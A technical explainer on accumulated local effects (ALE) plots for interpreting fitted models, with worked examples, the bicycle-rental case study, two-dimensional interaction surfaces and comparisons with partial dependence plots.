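| Observation | x1 | x2 | Bin | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
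| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 0.5 |
| F | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 0.5 |

A and B have different predictions because their values of x2 differ, but they have the same local effect. For B it is

(0.3 + 0.4²) − (0.1 + 0.4²) = 0.2.

The term 0.4² appears in both predictions and cancels in their difference. Apley and Zhu compare this to the paired differences that statisticians use to remove nuisance factors. In a trial that measures each patient before and after a treatment, for example, taking the difference removes the effect of whatever stays constant about the patient.

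The bin averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Adding them up gives a curve that is 0 at x1 = 0.1, 0.2 at 0.3, 0.4 at 0.5 and 0.9 at 1, which equals x1 − 0.1. To centre the curve, we give every observation the curve's value at the upper edge of its bin, then subtract the mean of these values, 0.5, from the curve. The final heights are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4.

An M plot of the same six observations averages their actual predictions. The average is 0.295 in the first bin and 1.575 in the last, a rise of 1.28. The mean of x1 rises by only 0.64 between these bins, and the other 0.64 comes from x2².

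For x2 we need new bins, with edges just under 0.1 and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first bin contains A and C, the second B and D, and the third E and F. This time x1 cancels, and the local effects are 0.08, 0.27 and 0.45. Their running totals are 0.08, 0.35 and 0.80, the values of x2² − 0.01 at the three upper edges.

### The definition

If f has a derivative with respect to the plotted feature, written f′ here, the ALE function is

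ALE(x) = ∫ E[ f′(z, C) | X = z ] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. The constant makes the mean over the data zero. In the example, f′ is 1 for X1 and 2·x2 for X2, and integrating gives x1 and x2².

ALE takes the derivative of the prediction with respect to x1 while holding x2 fixed, averages it over x2, and then integrates. If x1 were the only feature, there would be nothing to average over, and integrating would just undo the derivative. The M plot averages the predictions without first taking this derivative, so its slope also includes the effect of the change in x2 that usually accompanies a change in x1.

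A regression tree has no useful derivative because its prediction is constant within a leaf and jumps at the thresholds. Apley and Zhu therefore define ALE in general as the limit of the binned calculation as the bins become narrower. For a tree, this limit is a sum of jumps, each averaged over the observations close to its threshold.

The estimate uses K bins with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. If nₖ is the number of observations in bin k, the uncentred curve at the upper edge of bin m is

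G(zₘ) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) ],

where k runs from 1 to m and i over the observations in bin k. Subtracting the mean of G over the data gives the ALE plot. Apley and Zhu place the edges at quantiles of the feature, so that all bins contain about the same number of observations. The bins are then narrow where data are plentiful and wide where they are sparse. Alibi's software requires at least four observations per bin by default and joins the values at the edges with straight lines. It also marks the feature's deciles on the axis, so a reader can see where the curve rests on few data.

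The local effects can be computed on observations that were not used to fit the model. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) fits random forests to four fifths of the data, computes the local effects on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every observation has been held out once. It then summarises each curve by the difference between its heights at the feature's 90th and 10th percentiles, which leaves out the ends of the range. This difference does not measure the curve's shape. In Apley and Zhu's example it would be about 0.8 for both features, since 0.9 − 0.1 and 0.9² − 0.1² are both 0.8.

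ALE needs ordered values because it adds up changes from one value to the next. For a categorical feature with no natural order, Apley and Zhu place categories next to each other if their observations have similar values for the other features. Moving an observation to a neighbouring category is then less likely to create an unusual combination of values. Alibi's documentation describes ALE results for such features as misleading and suggests leaving them out.

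### Results for the tree and for 50 neural networks

The eight-leaf tree shows how ALE works on a model that predicts poorly away from the line. At x1 = 0.195, almost all nearby observations have x2 below 0.345, so the average jump is 0.236, close to the full 0.240. The partial dependence rose by only 0.083 there. The table compares the total changes, calculated from the eight-leaf tree and the distribution of the features.

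| Change in the feature | True effect | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| x2 from 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because an eight-leaf tree's predictions change in large steps and other endpoints would give somewhat larger errors. The 100-leaf tree approximates the formula in much smaller steps. Its ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, and both were much more accurate than the partial dependence and M plots.

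For their second example, Apley and Zhu kept the same features but added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the response, and replaced the tree with a neural network with ten hidden units. They generated 50 data sets of 200 observations and fitted a network to each. The ALE curves for both features were close to the truth every time. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

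The networks' accuracy did not reveal this. Their cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, and even the true formula could reach only about 0.972 because of the noise. Like Hooker and Mentch's networks, these networks differed mainly in the empty corners, and those differences affect the partial dependence curves.

Palar and colleagues give engineers corresponding advice, recommending partial dependence and ICE plots for independent inputs and ALE plots for correlated ones.

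### Why ALE recovers the terms of an additive model

In the hand calculation, ALE returned x1 and x2² exactly. The same happens whenever the plotted feature does not interact with any other, so that f = g(x) + h(C). The local effect of observation i in bin k is then

f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) = g(zₖ) + h(cᵢ) − g(zₖ₋₁) − h(cᵢ) = g(zₖ) − g(zₖ₋₁).

This difference is the same for every observation in the bin, so it is also the bin's average. In the sum over bins 1 to m, the intermediate values of g cancel, leaving g(zₘ) − g(z₀). The ALE curve therefore equals g at the bin edges, apart from a constant.

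The proof does not depend on how the features are distributed or how strongly they are correlated, and it holds for any number of bins as long as none is empty. Alibi assumes uniform conditional distributions when deriving the ALE curves for the similar model 3x1 + 2x2², but this is unnecessary. The derivative with respect to x1 is 3 whatever the distribution of x2.

Interactions among the other features do not change the local effects of the plotted feature. *SAILS* (Heiß et al., 2026) states the general rule that a local effect depends only on the terms of f that contain the plotted feature. In f = x1 + x2·x3, for example, the product cancels from every local effect of x1. When the plotted feature interacts with a correlated feature, the ALE curve also depends on the correlation, which makes the curve harder to interpret.

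Partial dependence plots also recover additive terms, unlike M plots. If Apley and Zhu's tree had learned x1 + x2² over the whole square, its partial dependence would have been correct too. But the tree is close to additive only near the line. In the eight-leaf version, the effect of x2 depends heavily on x1 in the empty corners, and the partial dependence plot averages over those corners.

### How to read the curve

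The height of an ALE curve shows how far a feature's contribution to the prediction is above or below its average over the data. In Alibi's plot for 3x1 + 2x2², the curve for x1 has a height of 0.75 at x1 = 0.7, so x1 contributes 0.75 more there than it does on average. The slope shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the feature, and Alibi advises readers to concentrate on the shape of the curve.

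Apley and Zhu warn against interpreting the ALE curve for x2 as the change in the response if x1 stayed fixed and x2 moved across its whole range. They consider this reading wrong even if f is additive, because such a move would go far outside the data.

Their illustration of the correct reading uses a feature with the effect x² and ten equal bins between 0 and 1. The local effects in the ten bins are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. Each is the average change in the prediction as the feature crosses that bin, for the observations in it. Ten separate plots of these effects would contain all the information in the ALE curve, but joining them end to end makes the shape easier to see.

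Each piece of an ALE curve comes from different observations. In the hand calculation, A and B determine the rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and E and F determine the rise from 0.5 to 1. Adding the curve's rise to the prediction at a single point can therefore give a wrong prediction elsewhere. For example, the eight-leaf tree predicts 0.118 at x1 = x2 = 0.1. Adding the ALE rise of 0.69 between x1 = 0.1 and x1 = 0.8 suggests a prediction of about 0.81 at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.1, but the tree predicts 0.358 there.

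The true formula gives 0.81 at that point, so the forbidden reading happens to be right about the process that generated the data. The data alone could not have shown this, because no observation lies near the point. An ICE curve correctly shows that the tree's prediction rises from 0.118 to 0.358 and no further, whether or not that prediction is accurate.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) aims to interpret the direct effects of the features on f, which in a linear regression are the coefficients. It measures a feature's importance by the variance of its ALE curve. In the example, this is about 0.083 for X1 and 0.089 for X2, so the features are almost equally important. Some other measures capture how much a feature matters once the rest are known. For a linear model with two correlated features, they multiply each feature's importance by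 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 0.97, this factor is about 0.06, and both features would appear to hardly matter.

### When the correlation is almost perfect

ALE avoids distant extrapolation, but it still moves each observation slightly to make its two predictions. The move is harmless only if the bins are narrow compared with the scatter of the data around the line. In the example, the difference between x2 and x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 50 bins of four observations, each bin is about 0.02 wide, and the moved points stay among the real ones. The last bin of the hand calculation is much too wide. It moves E from x1 = 0.7 to 0.5 while x2 stays at 0.8, which puts E more than four standard deviations from the line. The exact formula is correct at that point, but a fitted tree might not be.

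If the noise in the features had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.05, even bins of 0.02 would be too wide, and 200 observations would be too few to fill much narrower ones. For models with derivatives, such as most neural networks, *DALE* (2022) avoids the problem by computing the derivative at each observation's own position. As *RHALE* (2023) points out, the bins can then be wide without creating unrealistic inputs. This method does not help with trees, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

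The definition itself works even if x2 equals x1 exactly. *DALE* includes an example of this, with x1 spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which the ALE curve falls with slope −1 up to x1 = 0.5 and is flat afterwards. One function with this curve is 1 − x1 − x2 where that is positive, and 0 elsewhere. An M plot of this function falls twice as steeply up to 0.5, because both features change at once. The partial dependence is (1 − x1)²/2, which is still falling at x1 = 0.75, even though a small change in x1 would not change the prediction for any observation near there.

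In that case the function is given in advance, but a fitted model is learned from the data. Data on the line x2 = x1 cannot determine how the prediction changes when one feature moves without the other. The three models in the next table make identical predictions for every observation on the line.

| Model | ALE for x1 | ALE for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2² | x1 | x2² |
| x1 + x1² | x1 + x1² | 0 |
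| x2 + x1² | x1² | x2 |

The ALE curves in the table omit their constants and are correct for each model. For any differentiable model, the slope of the prediction along the line is the sum of its slopes in the two features, so the two ALE curves must add up to the M plot. In the table, they always add up to t + t², where t is the common value of the features. The data determine this sum but not how it is divided between the two features, which depends on the learning algorithm.

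At a correlation of 0.97, the data still contain some information about how the effect is divided between the two features. In a linear regression with two features, this correlation makes the standard errors of the coefficients about four times as large as they would be without correlation, and a correlation of 0.999 makes them about 22 times as large. Apley and Zhu's networks had enough data to separate the effects despite the noise, but with a correlation much closer to 1, or more noise, their ALE curves would have varied more too.

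Grömping found that ALE can fail at a correlation of −0.9. She simulated 2,000 observations from a linear formula with two features and an interaction, and fitted two random forests. Each split could use the better feature in the first forest, but had to use a randomly picked one in the second. Both forests had an R² of 95.3 per cent on the training data, but on a grid that included the corners with no observations, their mean squared errors were 133 and 336 respectively. For the second forest, neither the partial dependence curve nor the ALE curve matched the one that a perfect model would have produced. The partial dependence curve was almost flat. The ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range, but fell slightly towards the ends, where there were few observations.

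Her forest had learned the wrong local effects, and any faithful description of it has to reproduce them. Zhu and Apley likewise attribute misleading results from poor models to f, not to the method. But an analyst with only one fitted model cannot tell from the ALE plot whether the model has learned the right local effects. Refitting gives some indication, though a forest may repeat the same error every time. If the curves for two correlated features change from one fit to the next while their sum stays the same, the data do not determine how the effect divides between them.

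The division matters most if someone later changes one feature without the other. Zhu and Apley give the example of two features with equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their effects nearly cancel in the training data, so the prediction barely varies, and a measure that divided this variation between them would give both features almost no importance. The slope of each ALE curve equals the feature's full coefficient, which an engineer who can set the two inputs independently would need to know.

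## Bicycle rentals in Washington: ALE plots in one and two dimensions

Apley and Zhu also tried ALE plots on real data, where the true effects are unknown, unlike in their simulations. The data cover 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals from the Capital Bikeshare system in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The response is the number of bicycles rented in an hour. The 11 features are the year, month, hour, day of the week, indicators for holidays and working days, a weather code, the temperature, the "feeling temperature", humidity and wind speed. The feeling temperature estimates how warm the air feels, given factors such as humidity and breeze. The weather code runs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). UCI, the repository that distributes the data, describes code 4 with terms such as heavy rain, thunderstorm, snow and fog.

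Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network with ten hidden units, which had a cross-validated R² of about 0.90. They set K to 100, so each bin of a continuous feature holds about 174 hours.

In the ALE curves, predicted rentals peak at about 8 a.m. and again between 5 and 6 p.m., and they fall as the weather gets worse or the wind gets stronger. The curve for month is lowest in January and highest in September and October. It probably peaks after the warmest months because temperature is a separate feature, so it leaves out most of the effect of summer warmth.

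### Feeling temperature

The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises until about 26 °C and then falls steadily. The partial dependence curve for the same network keeps rising, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu find the ALE curve much easier to believe, since 26 °C is close to ideal for cycling around a city and few people want to cycle in extreme heat.

The curves differ because they average over different hours. To compute the partial dependence at 40 °C, we give all 17,393 hours a feeling temperature of 40 °C and leave the other features unchanged. A January night then feels like 40 °C while its actual temperature stays near freezing. The network had no training data for such hours. The ALE curve at 40 °C uses only hours that felt about that hot, so their actual temperature, month and humidity are realistic for such heat.

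Common sense is only weak evidence that the ALE curve is right, though. People's expectations are about heat as a whole, while the ALE curve shows how the prediction changes when the feeling temperature changes and the actual temperature does not. The two temperatures are highly correlated, so the data contain little information about how the effect of heat divides between them. If the ALE curve for actual temperature kept rising above 26 °C, it could offset some or all of the fall. Refitting the network without the actual temperature would be one way to check, since a single curve would then show the combined effect.

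The two kinds of plot can agree even when features are correlated. SLDS LMU's *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, shows both for a model of daily bicycle rentals, and the curves for temperature and humidity have similar shapes in each.

Economists have a similar problem with age and tenure, the time a worker has spent at a firm. Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, fitted boosted trees to about 3.4 million yearly wage records from Portugal. The model accounted for about half of the variance in log wages at firms left out of the fitting. A partial dependence plot for tenure would include impossible workers, such as 25-year-olds with 30 years at their firm, so they added ALE plots to their partial dependence plots. The ALE curve for age rises steeply through the late twenties and thirties and flattens in the forties. The curve for tenure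 dips in the first few months and then rises, most clearly after about a year. Bakirov and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects traineeships and temporary contracts with low pay. If so, the dip is an effect of contract type rather than tenure.

Bakirov and colleagues also found that wages hardly rise with tenure for workers in generic jobs but rise clearly for managers. They showed the difference with a separate partial dependence plot for each group. A single ALE curve for tenure averages over both groups, but a two-dimensional ALE plot can show this kind of interaction between any two features, including continuous ones.

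### The second difference

A one-dimensional ALE plot starts from the change in the prediction when one feature moves across a bin. A two-dimensional plot uses how much that change differs when a second feature also moves across a bin. Bins for both features divide the plane into rectangular cells, and each observation falls into one of them.

Let a cell run from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ in the first feature and from wₘ₋₁ to wₘ in the second, and let cᵢ stand for the other features of observation i. We run the model four times, once for each corner of the cell, and compute

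Δᵢ = [ f(zₖ, wₘ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ, cᵢ) ] − [ f(zₖ, wₘ₋₁, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ₋₁, cᵢ) ].

The first bracket is the effect of the first feature along the top edge of the cell, and the second is its effect along the bottom edge. Their difference, Δᵢ, is called the second difference. The table shows the calculation on an invented cell for the additive model x1 + x2² and the product x1·x2.

| Corner | x1 | x2 | x1 + x2² | x1·x2 |
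|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Top left | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Bottom left | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Second difference | | | 0 | 0.04 |

In the additive model, moving x1 from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to the prediction along both edges of the cell, so the second difference is zero, as it is in every cell of any additive model. In the product model, the same move adds 0.14 when x2 is 0.7 and 0.10 when x2 is 0.5. The second difference is 0.04, the width of the cell times its height.

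### From cells to a surface

To turn the second differences into a plot:

1. Divide the range of each feature into K bins, which gives K² cells.
2. Compute the second difference for every observation across its own cell.
3. Average the second differences within each cell.
4. At each grid point, add up the averages of all the cells below it and to its left. Call the result H.
5. Treat H as if it were a model, compute its ALE curve for each of the two features, and subtract both curves from H.
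6. Subtract the mean over the data.

For a model with derivatives, the limit of step 4 as the cells shrink is

H(x1, x2) = ∫∫ E[ f₁₂(z, w, C) | X1 = z, X2 = w ] dz dw,

where the integrals run from the lowest value of each feature up to x1 and x2. The mixed derivative f₁₂ measures how fast the slope in the first feature changes as the second feature increases.

Step 5 is necessary because the adding up starts at the left and bottom edges of the grid, so H is always zero there and depends on an arbitrary choice of starting corner. For example, suppose the model is x1·x2, both features have bin edges at 0, 1 and 2, and there is one observation at the centre of each of the four cells. Every second difference is 1, so H is 1 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and 4 at (2, 2), which means it equals x1·x2 at every grid point.

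When x1 rises from 0 to 1, H rises by 0 where x2 is 0, by 1 where x2 is 1, and by 2 where x2 is 2. The average rise over the data is 1, as it is when x1 rises from 1 to 2. Before centring, the ALE curve of H for x1 is therefore x1, and the curve for x2 is x2. Subtracting both curves from H leaves x1·x2 − x1 − x2, which has a mean of −1, so the centred surface is (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1).

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
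|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

These averages use the midpoint of each cell, as in *R/ALEPlot.R*, the code Apley and Zhu released. The formulas in their paper use the upper edges, which makes little difference when the cells are small.

The surface is positive where both features are low or both are high, so the prediction there is higher than the two main effects alone would give. Adding the main effects and the mean prediction to the surface gives back the model. In this example the main effects are x1 − 1 and x2 − 1, and the mean prediction is 1. At the point (2, 2), the surface, both main effects and the mean prediction are each 1, and they add up to 4, or 2 · 2. At (0, 0), the surface and the mean prediction are each 1 and the main effects are each −1, so the sum is zero.

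Apley and Zhu prove that the finished surface has no main effects, meaning that its ALE curve for either feature is zero everywhere. They also prove that, if the model has no interactions among three or more features, the surface shows the correct interaction between the two plotted features, apart from terms that depend on only one of them. This holds even when the features are correlated.

### Hour and weather

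In the bicycle model, the plot for hour and weather ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals. This range of about 110 is almost as large as that of the main effect of weather, so the interaction is strong. Bad weather reduces predicted rentals most during the rush hours and, more generally, at times when many people cycle.

The plot is easy to misread without the main effects. Around midnight, the surface rises as the weather gets worse, but this doesn't mean that storms attract cyclists at night. To see why, suppose a model predicts the following rentals, and the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of hour.

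| | Good weather | Bad weather | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals at midnight | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Rentals at 5 p.m. | 500 | 300 | −200 |
| Main effect of weather | 54 | −54 | −108 |
| Interaction at midnight | −46 | 46 | 92 |
| Interaction at 5 p.m. | 46 | −46 | −92 |

Bad weather reduces rentals by 108 on average, but by only 16 at midnight, because hardly anyone is cycling then. The interaction accounts for the difference of 92, so at midnight it rises from −46 to 46 as the weather worsens, even though rentals fall. A positive slope in the surface means only that bad weather reduces rentals less at that hour than on average.

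Apley and Zhu therefore plot the surface with and without the main effects. The plot without them makes the size of the interaction easier to judge. The plot with them shows the joint effect more clearly, and in it worse weather reduces predicted rentals at every hour.

They also suggest that the effects of hour and weather might be multiplicative. In the invented example, bad weather reduces rentals by 40 per cent at both times of day. A model of the logarithm of rentals would then need no interaction, because multiplying rentals by 0.6 subtracts a constant from their logarithm. An analyst who sees a surface like this one can try this simpler model.

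### Weak interactions and colour scales

Software often draws the surface as a coloured map with contour lines. In *R/ALEPlot.R*, the colours of each map run from the lowest to the highest value of that surface, so a negligible interaction gets the same range of colours as a strong one.

An example in *Package 'ALEPlot'* (Apley 2018), the software's manual, illustrates the danger. The response is x1 + 2·x2² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 500 observations have independent features between 0 and 1. The true formula has no interactions, but the fitted linear regression includes a product term for every pair of features. The noise gives the coefficient of x1·x2 a standard error of about 0.054. If the estimate is one standard error from zero, the surface has a range of about 0.027, while the true main effects have ranges of 1 and 2. Its map would still have the same saddle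 shape and equally strong colours as the map for a real product x1·x2. Readers could tell that the interaction is tiny only from the numbers on the contour lines.

A reader should therefore compare the range of the surface with the ranges of the two main effects. In the bicycle model, the ratio of these ranges is close to one for weather. In the Munich slides, the colour scale of the surface for temperature and humidity spans about 400 rentals a day, from −100 to 300, while the main effects of humidity and temperature span roughly 1,200 and 1,500. The interaction is noticeable but clearly smaller than either main effect. The slides place this surface next to a partial dependence surface for the same two features, whose colour scale runs from 3,000 to 5,000. Comparing their colours would be misleading because the partial dependence surface includes the main effects.

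Analysts can avoid the problem by using the same colour scale for all of these plots, but a common scale does not show whether an interaction is real.

### Empty cells and thin cells

Two-dimensional plots need far more data than one-dimensional ones. With 100 bins for each of two continuous features, the 17,393 hours are spread over 10,000 cells, an average of fewer than two hours per cell. Okoli's *Package 'ale'* documents a newer R package that by default allows up to 1,000 bins for a single feature but only ten per feature for a pair. With at most 100 cells, the bicycle data would average at least about 174 hours per cell.

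Cells with few observations are not a problem if the model has no interactions among three or more features, because every observation in a cell then has the same second difference. Otherwise, the average over one or two observations can be far from the average that more data would give.

When the two plotted features are correlated, many cells contain no observations. For temperature and feeling temperature, nearly all hours lie close to a diagonal line, and most of the grid is empty. ALE keeps the other features realistic, but it cannot avoid extrapolating to empty cells, which are combinations of the two plotted features that the data do not contain. The sums in step 4 need a value for every cell, so the software has to supply one for each empty cell.

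To fill a cell that contains no data, Apley and Zhu recommend a weighted average of the values of up to ten of the nearest cells that do. The code in *R/ALEPlot.R* instead copies the value of the single nearest one, as Apley also describes. The *ALEPlot compatibility* code in Okoli's package does the same to match ALEPlot. By default, ALEPlot draws empty cells like any others, but users can change a setting to cover them with black rectangles.

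Apley and Zhu show that changing the made-up value of an empty cell outside the convex hull of the data does not change the surface inside the hull. The convex hull is the area that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. Suppose the data lie along a falling diagonal and the empty cell is below them, near the bottom left corner. Adding 1 to this cell raises H by 1 at every point above it and to its right. Within the hull, this change is the same as a step in the first feature plus a step in the second, minus a constant. Steps 5 and 6 remove all three. Changing the value of an empty cell inside the hull can change the surface there.

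The plot for hour and weather has a related weakness. The hour has 24 values and the weather code has four, so many of the 100 quantiles coincide. *R/ALEPlot.R* removes the duplicates, which leaves at most 23 bins for hour and three for weather, or 69 cells. Only three hourly records in the two years have weather code 4, so at least 20 of the 23 cells between codes 3 and 4 are empty, and the software fills them with values copied from other cells.

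Those copies may come from a different time of day. The code measures distance as a share of each feature's range, so one step in the weather code counts as much as almost eight hours. An empty cell for the worst weather at 8 a.m. could receive the value for the same weather in the early afternoon rather than for slightly better weather at 8 a.m. The extremes of an interaction often lie at the edge of the plot, so part of the range from −50 to +60 may depend on these three hours. The comparison between weather codes 1, 2 and 3 is more reliable.

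### Categories without an order

A feature such as season needs an order before the ALE calculation can start. R's default order is alphabetical, which would put summer next to winter. Moving summer days into winter while keeping their temperatures would create winter days of 30 °C.

Apley and Zhu's software places similar categories next to each other. For each pair of categories, it measures how much the distribution of every other feature differs, then adds up these differences over the features. For a numerical feature, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a categorical feature, it uses half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of each value. Both measures range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

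Multidimensional scaling then gives each category a position on a line so that the distances between positions match the measured differences as closely as possible. The plot shows the categories in the same order as the line. Suppose temperature is the only other feature and the distances between seasons are as follows.

| | Spring | Autumn | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
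| Spring | | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Autumn | | | 0.6 |

The order is then winter, spring, autumn, summer, or the reverse. To find the step from winter to spring, *R/ALEPlot.R* changes winter days to spring and spring days to winter, and calculates how much each prediction changes. It reverses the sign of the changes for the spring days, then averages over both groups. It doesn't have to change any day directly from winter to summer or from summer to winter.

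For an additive model, any order gives the same height for each category, because the steps are differences between fixed values. When the feature interacts with others, the heights can depend on the order. The difference between winter and summer then combines three steps, each averaged over different days, and another order would use other steps. A bar chart does not show whether the heights depend on the order.

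Analysts can also disagree about which features have an order. Apley and Zhu treat month and hour as numbers, while scikit-learn's example with bicycle data treats the date and time features as categories. Numerical order is imperfect for hours because it puts 11 p.m. and midnight at opposite ends of the plot.

### Computing cost

An ALE plot needs two predictions per observation for one feature and four for a pair, whatever the number of bins. Partial dependence needs K·n predictions for one feature and K²·n for a pair. The table gives these counts for the bicycle data with K = 100, along with the times Apley and Zhu measured on a laptop.

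| Plot | Predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, one feature | 34,786 | under 1 second |
| Partial dependence, one feature | 1.7 million | about 5 seconds |
| ALE, two features | 69,572 | under 1 second |
| Partial dependence, two features | 174 million | about 8 minutes |

If an analyst increases the number of cells in proportion to the number of observations, doubling the data doubles the computation for a two-dimensional ALE plot and quadruples it for a two-dimensional partial dependence plot.

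A partial dependence surface takes eight minutes to compute on a full grid of 100 by 100 values. Hour and weather have only 96 possible combinations, so a surface for them would need about 1.7 million predictions and take about five seconds. For continuous features, using a random sample of 1,000 hours would reduce the time from eight minutes to about half a minute.

For tree ensembles, the algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues removes most of the remaining difference in computing time. They tested it on a fraud detection data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using 100 trees and five grid values per feature. Computing partial dependence for all 78,606 pairs of features took 19 seconds, compared with an estimated 35 days for scikit-learn. ALE would need four predictions per row for each pair instead of 25, which would still take five to six days at scikit-learn's speed.

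With this algorithm, partial dependence can be the faster way to search a large tree ensemble for interacting pairs. But the algorithm computes the same averages as the slower methods, including predictions for combinations of feature values that do not occur. If features are strongly correlated, an analyst can use the search to choose candidate pairs and then draw ALE plots for the few that look important. The search could still miss an interaction that appears only near the data, because partial dependence also averages over all the other combinations.

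## The product of two correlated features: what an ALE curve means when features interact

ALE curves recover the terms of an additive model exactly, so their correct shape is undisputed for such models, but statisticians disagree about what the curve should look like when the plotted feature interacts with a feature it is correlated with. Apley and Zhu discuss the simplest case, the model f = x1·x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. Partial dependence and ALE give different main effects for this model, and the difference doesn't come from extrapolation or estimation error, because we know the formula in advance.

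### Deriving the two main effects

For the partial dependence on x1, we average x1·X2 over the marginal distribution of X2, which has a mean of zero:

PD(x1) = x1 · E[X2] = 0.

For the ALE curve, we start from the derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1, which is x2. Among observations with X1 = z, the mean of X2 is ρz. Integrating ρz up to x1 gives ½ρx1² plus a constant, and since X1² has a mean of 1, the centred curve is

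ALE(x1) = ½ρ(x1² − 1).

The curve for x2 has the same form. For the second-order term, the accumulated second differences give x1·x2, apart from terms in one feature. Subtracting the ALE main effects of this product leaves

x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²).

The product has a mean of ρ and so does the part subtracted, so this term already averages zero. Adding the mean prediction, the two main effects and the interaction gives back the model:

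ρ + ½ρ(x1² − 1) + ½ρ(x2² − 1) + x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²) = x1·x2.

The partial dependence parts also add up to the model, but Asashiba and colleagues point out that this requires centring each effect and subtracting the lower-order ones. The main effects are then zero and the interaction is x1·x2 − ρ.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0 | 0.9 |
| ALE main effect at x1 = 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
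| ALE main effect at x1 = −1 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE main effect at x1 = −2 or 2 | 0 | 1.35 |
| ALE interaction at (2, 2) | 4 | 0.4 |
| ALE interaction at (2, −2) | −4 | −7.6 |
| Partial dependence main effect | 0 | 0 |
| Partial dependence interaction at (2, 2) | 4 | 3.1 |
| Partial dependence interaction at (2, −2) | −4 | −4.9 |

When ρ is 0, the ALE curve is flat even though the model contains only an interaction. Raising x1 by one unit changes the prediction by x2, which lies between about −2 and 2 for most observations, and these changes cancel in every bin. As in the first ICE simulation, averaging hides opposite effects, and an ALE plot does not prevent this.

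When ρ is 0.9, the ALE curve is a parabola. Observations with a high x1 mostly have a positive x2, so raising x1 raises their predictions, while those with a low x1 mostly have a negative x2, so raising x1 lowers theirs. The main effects now include part of the interaction, so the second-order term is smaller where the data are. Its standard deviation over the data is 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 here and 1 without correlation.

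### A straight-line model with a bent curve

Grömping found the same behaviour in a linear model with a product term,

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2,

where x1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x2 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Raising x2 by one unit changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1·x1. Partial dependence uses the overall mean of x1, so its slope is 0.5 everywhere. ALE uses the mean of x1 among observations with a similar x2, and its slope is 0.5 + 0.04ρ(x2 − 50).

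| Slope for x2 | x2 = 40 | x2 = 50 | x2 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, any ρ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE, ρ = −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ALE, ρ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ALE, ρ = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

This model's ICE curves and partial dependence curve are all straight lines. When the features are correlated, the ALE curve bends because it joins slopes from different observations. Someone who sees only the ALE curve could easily conclude that x2 has a nonlinear effect.

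The example also disproves a statement in the introduction to Okoli's ale package, which lists as an advantage of ALE that its values are "not affected by the presence of interactions". Adding the product term reverses the ALE slope for x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, even when the features are independent. The statement holds only for interactions among the other features, because these cancel out of the local effects.

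### Which main effect is right?

Grömping considers the bend a serious defect. She compares the ALE curve with the M plot, which statisticians reject because it mixes a feature's effect with the effects of correlated features. In her model, the product term gives the M plot a quadratic part twice as large as the one in the ALE curve. For f = x1·x2, the M plot is ρx1² and the ALE curve contains ½ρx1². She argues that ALE has the same flaw for local changes that M plots have for predictions, and calls it "conceptually flawed" whenever correlations and interactions both matter. The partial dependence slope of 0.5, by contrast, equals the coefficient of x2 in a linear regression that omits the product.

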